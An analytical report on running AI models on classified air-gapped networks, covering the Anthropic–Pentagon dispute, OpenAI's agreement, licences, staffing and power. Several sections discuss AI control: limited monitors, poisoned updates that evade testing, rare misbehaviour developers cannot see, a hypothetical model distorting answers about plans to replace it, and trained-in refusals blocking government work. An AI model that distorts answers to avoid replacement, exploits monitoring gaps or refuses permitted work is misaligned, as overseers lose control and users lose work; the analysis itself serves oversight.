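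When Microsoft announced approval for the Top Secret service in January 2025, it said that customers' training data would stay inside that cloud, where OpenAI could not access it. Microsoft was saying that customers could fine-tune OpenAI models on Top Secret data, but there seems to be no public account of an agency doing so.

By the spring of 2026, the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to a defense official cited by *MIT Technology Review*. The Decoder reported that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need clearances to see it, and tests would begin with unclassified data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the work would take place in a data center approved for classified projects. Neither account describes a finished model.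 On a smaller scale, the weapons laboratories had already trained Chandler, their shared pilot model, on their own documents.

The main objection is that training could expose secrets to people who have clearances but aren't authorized to see those particular secrets. A search system can check whether a user may read a document, but once training has spread the document's contents through billions of weights, there is no separate file to restrict. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares documents for AI systems, told German that if every analyst's assistant held all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". An analyst who works on Iraq could ask for the names of informants in Asia. Raymond's company sells part of the alternative, a searchable library, but the problem he describes is real. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called the problem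 a catch-22, since a model with too little information can't do its job.

An agency could reduce the problem by training a separate version for each group of users. A common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Suppose one layer of a model contains a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or about 67 million. The method learns two narrow tables, one of 8,192 by 16 and the other of 16 by 8,192. Multiplied together, they produce a correction for the whole table, but they contain only 262,144 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many. An agency could store one large model and many small adapters, and load each adapter only for people cleared to see its training data.

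Fine-tuning all the weights takes many more chips than running the model. A common setup uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software also has to store the proposed change to each weight and a record of earlier changes. A trillion-weight model would need 16,000 gigabytes before counting the training examples. If 75 percent of each chip's 96 gigabytes is usable, that takes 223 chips, compared with 14 to run the same model at one byte per weight. Venado's 2,560 AI chips have enough memory, but its operators would also need the weights and the right software.

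Training a new frontier model from scratch is much harder. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024. If each of Venado's AI chips had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ calculations per second and training ran at 40 percent of that speed, the whole machine would need about 14 months to match that. A cut-off laboratory with Venado could adapt a model it already had, but would struggle to replace it with a much better one.

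Fine-tuning would still make a site less dependent on its supplier. Without waiting for a delivery, cleared staff could teach the model new terms, correct repeated mistakes or change which requests it refuses. Their independence would depend on who controlled the weights and training software. An agency that fine-tuned a model through Microsoft's service would need less from OpenAI but would still rely on Microsoft. Livermore has more freedom with the open-weight models on its own machines.

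This independence can make a model harder to keep safe and up to date. Further training can weaken the model's refusals, so the results of the developer's original safety tests may no longer apply. Weights trained on Secret reports would presumably be Secret too, so developer staff without clearances could not examine them to diagnose problems. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained on. When the developer releases a better model, the site has to repeat the training and testing, which gives a heavily customized site a reason to keep its old model longer.

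## What the developer can see and control after delivery

Once a model is running on a classified network, its developer has little control over it. Someone with access to that network has to read the logs, install new versions and switch the service off if something goes wrong. Depending on the arrangement, this work could be done by a cloud company, a defense contractor, the developer's cleared staff or the government.

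### Four ways to run a model

OpenAI supplies the weights for GPT-5.2 in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, and Microsoft runs the machines and the surrounding software. Microsoft's cleared administrators keep the service running, and the agency using it decides which of its people have access.

A contractor such as Palantir adds another layer between the developer and the analyst. The analyst works in Palantir's software, which sends questions to a model on a cloud company's machines and returns the answers. Palantir can choose the instructions, documents and tools that the model gets with each question, so it can change what the model does without altering its weights.

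A developer can also put its own cleared staff on the classified network, as OpenAI promised to do in a February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. These staff can run filters and investigate odd answers on the spot, but they need the government's permission to be there.

Laboratory staff run OpenAI's o3 on Venado, a government-owned machine. When OpenAI announced the partnership in January 2025, it promised safety consultations with its researchers who hold security clearances. It is unclear whether those researchers can read o3's logs or whether any of OpenAI's filters run on Venado.

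The table shows who probably holds each kind of control. The rows for the contractor and the developer's staff draw on court records and OpenAI's statement. The other two rows are mostly inferences from who runs the machines.

| Who runs the model | Who can read the logs | Who can change the model | Who runs the safety stack | Who can stop the service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud company (GPT-5.2 in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud) | The agency, and the cloud company's cleared staff if the agency allows it | The cloud company, with approved versions from the developer | The cloud company | The cloud company or the agency |
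| Contractor (Claude in Palantir's software) | The agency, and the contractor if the agency allows it | The contractor and cloud company, with approved versions from the developer | The contractor, cloud company or agency, but not the developer | The contractor, cloud company or agency |
| Developer's cleared staff (OpenAI's 2026 agreement) | The agency, and OpenAI's cleared staff as far as the agency allows | OpenAI, with government approval | OpenAI | The agency or cloud company; OpenAI can end the contract |
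| Government (o3 on Venado) | The laboratory | The laboratory, though new versions come from OpenAI | Probably the laboratory | The laboratory |

An operator can stop a model in seconds by shutting down the serving software. A developer that ends its contract only stops supplying new versions, and the weights already on the machines remain usable until someone with access deletes them.

A developer could in principle keep more control over a delivered model by encrypting its weights with a key that expires unless the developer renews it each month. There seems to be no public example of this on a classified network. A military customer would probably not accept this arrangement, because a late renewal could stop the model during an operation.

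One company's models can also run under several arrangements at once. OpenAI's models run in Microsoft's classified clouds, in Palantir's Maven system and on Venado, so a promise OpenAI makes about one does not necessarily cover the others.

### Anthropic's sworn statements

Much of the public evidence about control after delivery comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which produced sworn statements and two court rulings in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. The usage policy barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up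 most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage its computer systems. He argued in part that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation, so the company had to explain what it could do to a model it had already delivered.

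Anthropic can do almost nothing to Claude once the Pentagon is using it, according to the company's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April. The brief quotes sworn statements that Anthropic has "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to modify or disable a running model. Anthropic also cannot make changes without the Pentagon's approval. It can influence how Claude behaves for the Pentagon only before the model goes into operational use.

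Anthropic cannot see what people ask Claude Gov. On its commercial service, safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was therefore only a promise in a contract, and the company would have had no technical means of noticing or stopping an analyst who broke it.

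Anthropic had an obvious interest in appearing to have little control, but the Pentagon, which could inspect its own systems, produced no evidence of a back door. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, treated the lack of access as undisputed. The statements cover models that reached the Pentagon through cloud companies and contractors, not a model on a government-owned machine, although a developer would presumably have no more access there.

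"No access" also means no access without permission. Anthropic has engineers with security clearances, and the Pentagon could let them work on a deployed model. The company says only the Pentagon could grant them this access, and they would work under Pentagon oversight.

### How the Pentagon's argument changed

The Pentagon was first concerned that Anthropic could shut Claude off remotely. In a memo dated March 2, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On March 17, he told the California court it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

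In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The Pentagon's lawyers later told the court that real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern". They now argued that Anthropic might poison a future version by training harmful behavior into it, then deliver it as a routine upgrade. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited this change as one reason to doubt that security was the real motive.

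In the separate case in Washington, Michael still raised the idea of control after delivery. According to Anthropic, he filed a declaration listing ways the company could continue to affect its models once the Pentagon had them. Anthropic answered that none of this had any basis in fact.

The argument about updates is much stronger than the one about a remote switch. An update to Claude replaces the old model with an entirely new one. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model with prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a model can pass tests like these and still misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger, so the tests might not catch a poisoned Claude.

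A poisoned update to ChatGPT or Grok might pose the same risk as one to Claude. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the only difference. If the Pentagon switched suppliers, it would still have to trust the new one. If poisoned updates were the only worry, the Pentagon could also have kept the version it had already tested and refused new ones, though that version would have become outdated.

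Michael also described a control that needed no technology. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. He considered this an approval role in military decisions. Anthropic denied wanting such a role and proposed contract language that disclaimed any veto. A requirement to call first might delay an officer who respected the contract, but Claude would work the same if nobody called.

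### Two rulings

Challenges under the two supply chain laws go to different courts, which reached opposite results. On August 27, Lin struck down the designation under one law. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and that no evidence suggested the company would sabotage its own model. She noted that Michael had e-mailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

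On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. He began with reasons that did not depend on a kill switch. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

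Katsas also took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Such a failure can happen without a signal from the developer, because a model that has learned to refuse certain requests will also refuse them on an isolated network.

The majority was right, as a technical matter, that training gives the developer a form of control that lasts after delivery. This control is crude, because the developer has to decide in advance what the model should refuse, cannot see whether it refuses the right things, and cannot correct a mistake without delivering a new model. The agency can also weaken it by fine-tuning the model.

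The majority's examples look weaker given the facts in Lin's order. The refusals she described involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in the military operation, but Anthropic did nothing to stop that use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

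*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The judges already appeared divided at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", while Henderson was scathing about Hegseth's decision.

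On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases.

The ruling could also affect developers that have no dispute with the Pentagon. The technology trade association CCIA objected to it in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), partly because it creates uncertainty for contractors. If trained-in refusals can help make a supplier a security risk, developers have a reason to deliver models with fewer of them, even though those refusals may be the only developer safeguard that still works on a classified network.

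### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, and accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims stronger protections than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The company lists three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

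OpenAI relies on three measures to enforce these limits. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI runs the safety stack and keeps full discretion over it. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". The company says this setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits, partly by running and updating classifiers, smaller models that flag forbidden requests.

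Anthropic's statement that a developer can see nothing after delivery and OpenAI's account can both be true, because they describe different arrangements. Anthropic handed Claude to partners, and the only monitor recorded scores that the company could not read. OpenAI planned to have its own staff and classifiers inside the classified environment. The staff could see when a classifier flagged a request and investigate it there, but they could not send the request to colleagues without clearances. OpenAI as a company would therefore still know only what the government allowed its staff to report.

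The companies' statements also differ as evidence. Anthropic made its statements under oath about a system already in use, and the government had strong reason to challenge them. OpenAI made its statement in a company announcement before its deployment had begun, addressing critics who wanted reassurance.

The word "independently" in OpenAI's claim is doubtful because its staff need government clearances, government accounts and permission to enter the building. If the Pentagon withdrew any of these, they could no longer see the system, although the model could keep running. The classifiers would also keep running, but new versions would have to cross the air gap and get approval like other software.

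Even a perfect classifier can detect only part of what happens. Suppose an analyst gives the model a list of phone numbers and asks which ones were in the same place on the same nights. The request could be part of a lawful search for a foreign spy or of illegal surveillance of Americans. The text may look the same in both cases, and the classifier cannot detect what the analyst does with the answer.

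The contract is also narrower than OpenAI's summary of it. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the agreement is tied to today's laws and policies, so a later change would not loosen it. The company also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. That is plausible for a drone that loses its radio link, but less so for a weapon with a reliable connection to a data center.

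On March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause to their contract against deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it does not claim that it could switch the model off remotely.

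In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He was a rival who had just lost the Pentagon's business, and nobody outside the classified network can check whether he was right. Outsiders can't verify whether the classifiers are running, how many requests they flag, who reviews the flags, or whether OpenAI's staff see all uses of the models or only some. They also can't tell how the safety layer works when people reach OpenAI's models through another company's software, such as Maven.

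### Removing Claude

The Pentagon's decision to drop Anthropic became an unplanned test of replacing a model that people on classified networks already relied on. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Anthropic dates the order to March 6 and the California court dates it to March 5, so the deadline fell on September 1 or 2.

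The Pentagon was already more than a week past the deadline on September 10, when Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. Vincent reported that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. At the average pace until then, about 90 percent in 188 days, the last tenth would have taken another 21 days, which fits Michael's forecast of finishing by the end of September. Whether the Pentagon finished by then is unconfirmed. The systems that people leave until last are often the hardest to move, and Michael did not explain how he measured the 90 percent.

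The delay can't be explained entirely by technical difficulty, because a court order also complicated the schedule. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic. Her order left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers by ordinary means, and the designation under the other law stayed in force.

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster. Within hours of Trump's order on February 27, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, announced that it was suspending Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. The government's personnel office blocked access immediately. Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems within about a week. NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

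The civilian cases show that turning off access to a model can be quick. The Pentagon needed six months because it wanted a replacement for Claude. Its users depended on Claude during active military operations, and contractors had built it into their products. Trade associations told the court that their members had to re-engineer what they sold to the government. The Pentagon also had to test each replacement.

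Conditions for the switch were unusually good. Several other developers had agreed to supply models, the Pentagon could bring new weights across the air gap, and cleared staff were available to install them. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. A site that received no new weights could switch only to a model it already had.

The slow pace matters more for safety than the missed deadline. Hegseth had declared an urgent national security risk but ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. The Pentagon judged that losing Claude at once would be worse than keeping a model it said it could not trust. Officials might make the same choice about a model that showed signs of misalignment, especially if the evidence was ambiguous and people were using the model in a war.

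Michael proposed having several models to correct the mistake of relying on one. This would make it easier to switch one off, provided that each system that used it could change to another without months of rebuilding. Having several would help less if they shared a fault, which might happen if their developers used similar training methods.

### Misbehavior the developer can't see

An air gap stops anyone at the developer from secretly changing or disabling the model, which protects the government from a hostile employee or a hacker who breaks into the company. It also keeps the people who know the model best from seeing how it behaves and correcting it directly. If a model on a public service begins to deceive users or help with attacks, the developer can notice, read the conversations, tighten the filters and train a better version. On a classified network, the developer normally learns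 of a problem only if somebody there recognizes and reports it.

Rare problems are especially easy to miss. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of a million. A public service with 100 million conversations a day would produce 100 cases daily, enough for the developer to find a pattern. A classified service with 10,000 users who each have five conversations a day would produce one case every 20 days. The person who saw it might dismiss it as an ordinary mistake.

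Agencies also have difficulty reporting problems to the developer. A conversation that shows the model's misbehavior may contain classified information, so the agency has to keep it on the classified network or remove so much that the developer can't reproduce the misbehavior.

A developer can still study copies of the same model outside the classified system. If the public version has a dangerous flaw, the classified version probably has it too. Studying the public version is less informative for Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained differently from the commercial version, for example so that it would not refuse to handle classified material. It also fails to reveal misbehavior that appears only in classified work. A model might answer honestly about public documents but give distorted answers when it reads secret plans to replace it, and the developer would have no such plans to test it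 with.

The agency can do some of the monitoring itself. It has few users to watch and can keep complete logs because it isn't bound by the privacy promises that a company makes to its customers. But security staff usually look for leaks and intruders, so they could miss a model that quietly gives bad advice. Cleared researchers from the developer, like those in OpenAI's agreement, would know better what to look for, but the government would have to let them read enough of the logs.

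Only the people who run the system can decide to shut the model down. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw in a version of Claude on a classified network, it could warn the agency and its partners and offer a replacement, but it would depend on them to turn the old model off.

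## The staff, software, parts and power that come from outside

The people who could turn off a classified model also keep it running, and many of them work for outside companies. An air-gapped system still needs these people, along with patches, spare parts, electricity and cooling water, and the air gap makes some of these needs harder to meet.

### Cleared staff

In a classified cloud, the cloud company's own cleared employees usually run the machines. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, laboratory staff do much of this work. According to the laboratory's job advertisement *Computing Systems Tec 3/4*, a senior technician installs equipment, manages spare parts and repairs some hardware down to individual components. The technician also reports failures on systems that the vendor supports, so the laboratory doesn't do every repair itself. Another advertisement, *Computing Systems Professional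 1/2*, lists a Q clearance or the ability to obtain one among the qualifications.

The computer's maker also provides help. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5* (2024), part of the call for bids on the laboratory's next weapons supercomputer, includes sections on hardware and software maintenance and on software analysts who would work on site.

Perlmutter, an unclassified supercomputer in California, shows how much help a large machine can need. HPE, which also built Venado, upgraded Perlmutter's internal network while scientists kept using the machine. In *Just One More Maintenance*, Jacobsen (2023) thanks HPE's site support team, a second team that stayed for the installation, and HPE engineers on Slack and Zoom. A classified machine could have both teams on site, but engineers could not inspect it over Zoom.

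Some of the people who repair laboratory computers have no clearance. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020) told companies bidding to supply the three weapons laboratories that it expected to give maintenance workers "non-cleared site specific badges", valid for a day to a year. Cleared employees would presumably have to escort them near classified equipment. OpenAI also has cleared researchers, but a model that is already running can keep answering questions without them.

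Replacing a cleared worker with a new recruit takes months. In mid-2026 the average contractor waited 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. For Top Secret clearances, the background investigation took 97 days, and officials then took another 126 days to decide whether to grant the clearance.

These averages cover every case. The government used to leave out the slowest tenth, which made the averages lower. Waits may not have grown since March, when ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret by the old method. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* reported 205 and 92 days across the whole government by the same method.

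Hiring someone who already has a clearance is much quicker. The Pentagon takes about two days to accept a worker whom another Pentagon organization has vetted, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*. The council also estimates that about 80 percent of workers can start after a preliminary decision, before the full check is complete. That figure comes from only about half of agencies and includes jobs far less sensitive than Top Secret work.

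The pool of cleared contractors is large. ClearanceJobs reports about 984,000 industry enrollments in continuous vetting, the automated checks that have largely replaced periodic reinvestigations. But few of these people are likely to know how to find a fault in a rack of AI accelerators. There seems to be no published count of unfilled jobs on classified AI systems, so the evidence of a shortage is indirect. Constantin considers clearance a tighter limit than chips, and ClearanceJobs describes employers competing hard for cleared workers.

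A site can't stockpile experts as it can spare parts, but it can train employees to do each other's jobs and keep complete manuals on the isolated network. If the AI model is still running after a fault, it could help by searching those manuals and suggesting causes.

### Digital escorts

Microsoft's use of "digital escorts" is the best-documented case of a government cloud that relied on experts its cleared staff could not replace. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade. Those systems held sensitive but unclassified data, at Impact Levels 4 and 5. The reporting is not evidence that foreign engineers worked on Microsoft's Secret or Top Secret clouds.

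Pentagon rules required people who handled this data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft's engineers worked all over the world, so the company hired escorts, Americans with clearances who typed for them. An engineer in China would take on a repair request and join a video call with an escort in the United States. The engineer sent commands, and the escort pasted them into the government system.

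Many escorts could not judge what they were pasting. Insight Global, a contractor that supplied them, advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. Applicants needed a Secret clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred". "People are getting these jobs because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers," one escort told ProPublica. The company's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China.

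Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that escorts would have "no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious, but he thought the damage would be limited. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, said that training and audit logs left minimal risk. ProPublica found no proof that anyone had used the arrangement for an attack.

Erickson also said that when an underlying cloud service breaks, only the Microsoft employees who work on that service know how to fix it. Pentagon officials raised the idea that Microsoft could hire more Americans with those skills. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who handled the talks, said the labor costs would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive.

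Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work in July 2025. In August the Pentagon announced an investigation, and Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered an outside audit, though it was unclear who would conduct it. According to ProPublica, new Pentagon rules issued in September allow only people from "non-adversarial countries" to work on the department's clouds and require escorts to be technically qualified in whatever they supervise. Cloud companies must also log who gave each command and which country that person came from.

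Congress put the ban into law in December. It covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and applies even when an American supervises the work, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025). GovWin IQ says the law bars citizens of those countries, while ProPublica says it bars people based there. Either version is narrower than Hegseth's demand that no engineer from any foreign country maintain Pentagon systems, so an engineer in India could apparently still work through a qualified escort. The law required a briefing to Congress by June 2026 and annual briefings for the next three years. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked in December about the investigation and audit.

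On an air-gapped cloud, an escort can't share a screen with an outside engineer. Cleared staff have to describe the problem without revealing anything classified, and the engineer can then try to reproduce it on the commercial version. Any fix has to cross the air gap like other software. This can work because the classified cloud closely copies the commercial one, but a site that lost contact with outside engineers would have to rely on what its own staff knew.

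### What expires when contact stops

Most installed software keeps working without its vendor. The main exceptions are licences and certificates with expiry dates.

The program that serves a model need not have any such date. NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment* explains how to run the company's model-serving software from local files, without an outside connection or access keys. If the software restarts and can't find the stored files it needs, it may try to download them and fail. A badly prepared site could therefore run a model for a year and then be unable to serve it after a routine restart.

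Nvidia enforces some licences through virtual GPUs, which let several virtual machines share one chip. Nvidia's *Licensing* says that a virtual machine without a licence works normally for 20 minutes, after which its computing speed drops to an idle level. If a licensed machine loses contact with Nvidia's online licence server, its performance degrades after seven days by default. It returns to full speed as soon as it gets a licence again.

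An isolated site can run its own licence server instead. Staff download a licence file from Nvidia's website, carry it in and load it by hand. In recent versions, the file is valid for three years from the download, according to Nvidia. A site that fetched a new file every year would therefore have two to three years left whenever contact stopped. Administrators can also set a grace period on a local server. For machines with no network at all, Nvidia offers licences stored in a file on the machine.

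The local server still needs an accurate clock. According to NVIDIA's notes on known problems, a machine can't get a licence if its clock is more than ten minutes off the server's.

Many AI systems don't need a licence server. The *NVIDIA Enterprise Licensing Guide*, an unofficial summary, says only the virtual GPU drivers require one. Rafay, a cloud software company, says the ordinary driver runs standard work without an enterprise licence when no virtual machines are involved. Supercomputers like Venado normally give programs whole chips, so Venado probably doesn't need a licence server. For some other uses, NVIDIA enforces its terms only through the licence agreement, so breaking them would be a legal problem but wouldn't stop the machine.

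Microsoft has one product that assumes a regular connection and another designed to work without one. The first runs groups of software containers on a customer's own Azure machines. Its certificates last 30 days, and if they expire, the customer may have to delete the whole group and install it again, according to Microsoft. The second is the disconnected version of Azure for customers' buildings. Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local* describes an air-gapped option in which staff carry updates in and fault logs out. The licence is in a small file that comes with the software. Customers pay by annual term, though the software may keep working after the term ends.

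Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that customers for that product must show a "validated business need" and stay within six months of the current version to keep their support. Microsoft now releases updates about monthly. A site that fell more than six months behind would lose support, though its machines might keep running.

| Software | If contact stops | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia model server with all its files stored locally | Keeps running | No expiry date in normal use |
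| Nvidia driver without virtual machines | Keeps running standard work | No licence check |
| Virtual GPUs using Nvidia's online licence server | Performance degrades | After 7 days by default |
| Virtual GPUs using a local licence server | Licences presumably run out, followed by any grace period | 3 years after the file's download |
| Azure container groups built for regular connection | May stop and need reinstalling | After 30 days |
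| Azure's disconnected version | Keeps running but loses support | More than 6 months behind on updates |

Drivers and firmware, the low-level software stored on chips and other parts, have no comparable expiry date. A site should keep copies of the versions it uses, because a replacement part may arrive with a different firmware version. The site generally can't write its own firmware for an accelerator, because the chip accepts only code with the maker's digital signature.

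A site with good enough staff can fix open-source programs itself, but it depends on Microsoft to fix Microsoft's code. The number of known flaws is also growing quickly. Dudley reported in *Renee Dudley's Techdirt Profile* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos model found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April 2026 alone. Microsoft could not fix them as fast as the model found them, and a cut-off site would miss the fixes it did make.

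### Replacement parts

No classified site can make its own AI accelerators. Nvidia designs them, a Taiwanese company manufactures the main chips in some of the world's most complicated factories, and their fast memory comes mostly from South Korea. On Venado, the processor and accelerator share one module, so a serious fault in either can require replacing both.

A trillion-weight model needs only about 14 of Venado's accelerators, so technicians could replace failed modules with working ones from the rest of the machine for years. This works less well for shared equipment. One cooling unit typically pumps liquid past the chips in several cabinets, so its failure can affect them all, and a failed network switch can cut off many healthy chips. A site needs spare pumps, seals, power supplies and switches even if it never runs short of accelerators.

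A good machine shop could make the simplest of these parts, such as brackets and pipe fittings, and staff could perhaps fit an ordinary industrial pump in place of the original. They could not make a network switch, but they could move one from a cabinet they no longer used.

In normal commercial service, the vendor replaces a failed part and takes the old one back. Cray's *CCS Parts Repair and Replacement*, an old manual from before HPE bought the company, tells customers to move the part and confirm that the fault follows it. They may also have to send log files before Cray approves a return. On a classified system, someone has to inspect those logs before they leave the site.

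Technicians may also lack the information they need for a repair. A proposal in Congress would have required companies to give the military enough technical data to fix its own equipment. The defense law for 2026 left the proposal out, according to Morgan Lewis' *Defense Funding and Policies Set for Next Year* (2025). Supporters expected lower costs and more flexibility, while opponents worried about trade secrets. An agency can still pay for repair data in its contracts, but it has to do so before an emergency.

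### Why failed drives don't go back

A broken storage drive may still contain secrets, because the fault could be in its electronics while the data remains intact. Staff can't reliably erase a drive that no longer accepts commands. Even a working solid-state drive is hard to wipe by overwriting, because it moves data among spare storage areas that ordinary programs can't reach. Encryption reduces the danger, but the site would have to be sure that nobody could recover the key.

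Operators of classified systems usually destroy failed drives. National Security Agency rules require them to grind solid-state drives into particles no more than two millimeters across. Before destroying a magnetic disk, they can scramble its data with a strong magnetic field. Computer makers sell support contracts that let customers keep failed drives and still receive replacements.

An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, which makes the part easier to release. But the circuit board may also have small memory chips that keep data, so security staff need to know about every one before they approve a return. If they can't be certain, they may destroy the board too.

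Each failed drive permanently reduces the stock of drives, because nobody can send it away for repair. Storage systems normally spread data over many drives to survive a few failures. The model's weights take up little space, so a site can keep several copies on unused drives. Users' documents and logs take up much more, and a site running short of drives could delete some of them to keep the model.

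### The age of the machines

Supercomputers at Los Alamos used to last five to six years on average and now last three to five, according to Vox. On that basis, Venado, which opened in April 2024, would be due for replacement between 2027 and 2029.

Laboratories replace computers at this age, though the old machines may still work. New machines do more calculations for the same electricity, and makers eventually stop supporting old ones. The Department of Energy said Crossroads was "nearing the end of its useful lifetime", according to Data Center Dynamics' *DOE and National Nuclear Security Administration details upcoming ATS-5 supercomputer*. Los Alamos still had Crossroads in 2026. A cut-off site that could not get a newer computer would have good reason to keep the old one.

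Los Alamos National Laboratory has to start planning its next supercomputer at about the time it switches on the current one, because a machine lasts three to five years and buying its replacement takes about four. The laboratory published a draft specification for Mission, the successor to Crossroads, in September 2023 and planned to accept the finished machine in August or September 2027. It had meant to invite bids in March 2024, but the final requirements are dated September 2024.

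### Power and water at Los Alamos

Gary Grider, the laboratory's computing director, told Vox that he had never expected power and water to take up so much of his attention. His 44,000-square-foot main computer room held six supercomputers when Vox visited in January 2026 and had space for two more.

The laboratory shares its electricity supply with Los Alamos County, and most of the power arrives over two long-distance lines. NNSA has planned a third because demand is outgrowing them. An on-site gas-fired plant can supply part of the load, but its fuel comes by pipeline. The gas might keep flowing if the power lines failed, but a wider emergency could cut off both.

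Data Center Dynamics described Crossroads as an 18-megawatt supercomputer when the laboratory invited bids. A large diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour, so running Crossroads at full power on such generators would take about 30,000 gallons a day, or around four tanker trucks of fuel.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water. The quantity is:

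water evaporated = heat removed ÷ heat needed to evaporate each kilogram

Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so one megawatt of heat evaporates about 0.42 kilograms a second, or roughly 9,500 gallons a day. Cooling towers use more than this because staff have to drain some of the water before minerals build up.

Running one AI model takes far less power. The 14 accelerators for the trillion-weight model draw up to about 14 kilowatts. Doubling that to allow for storage, networking and cooling gives about 28 kilowatts.

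| Daily need | 18-megawatt supercomputer | One copy of a trillion-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 432 megawatt-hours | 0.67 megawatt-hours |
| Diesel, if generators supply all of it | About 30,000 gallons | About 50 gallons |
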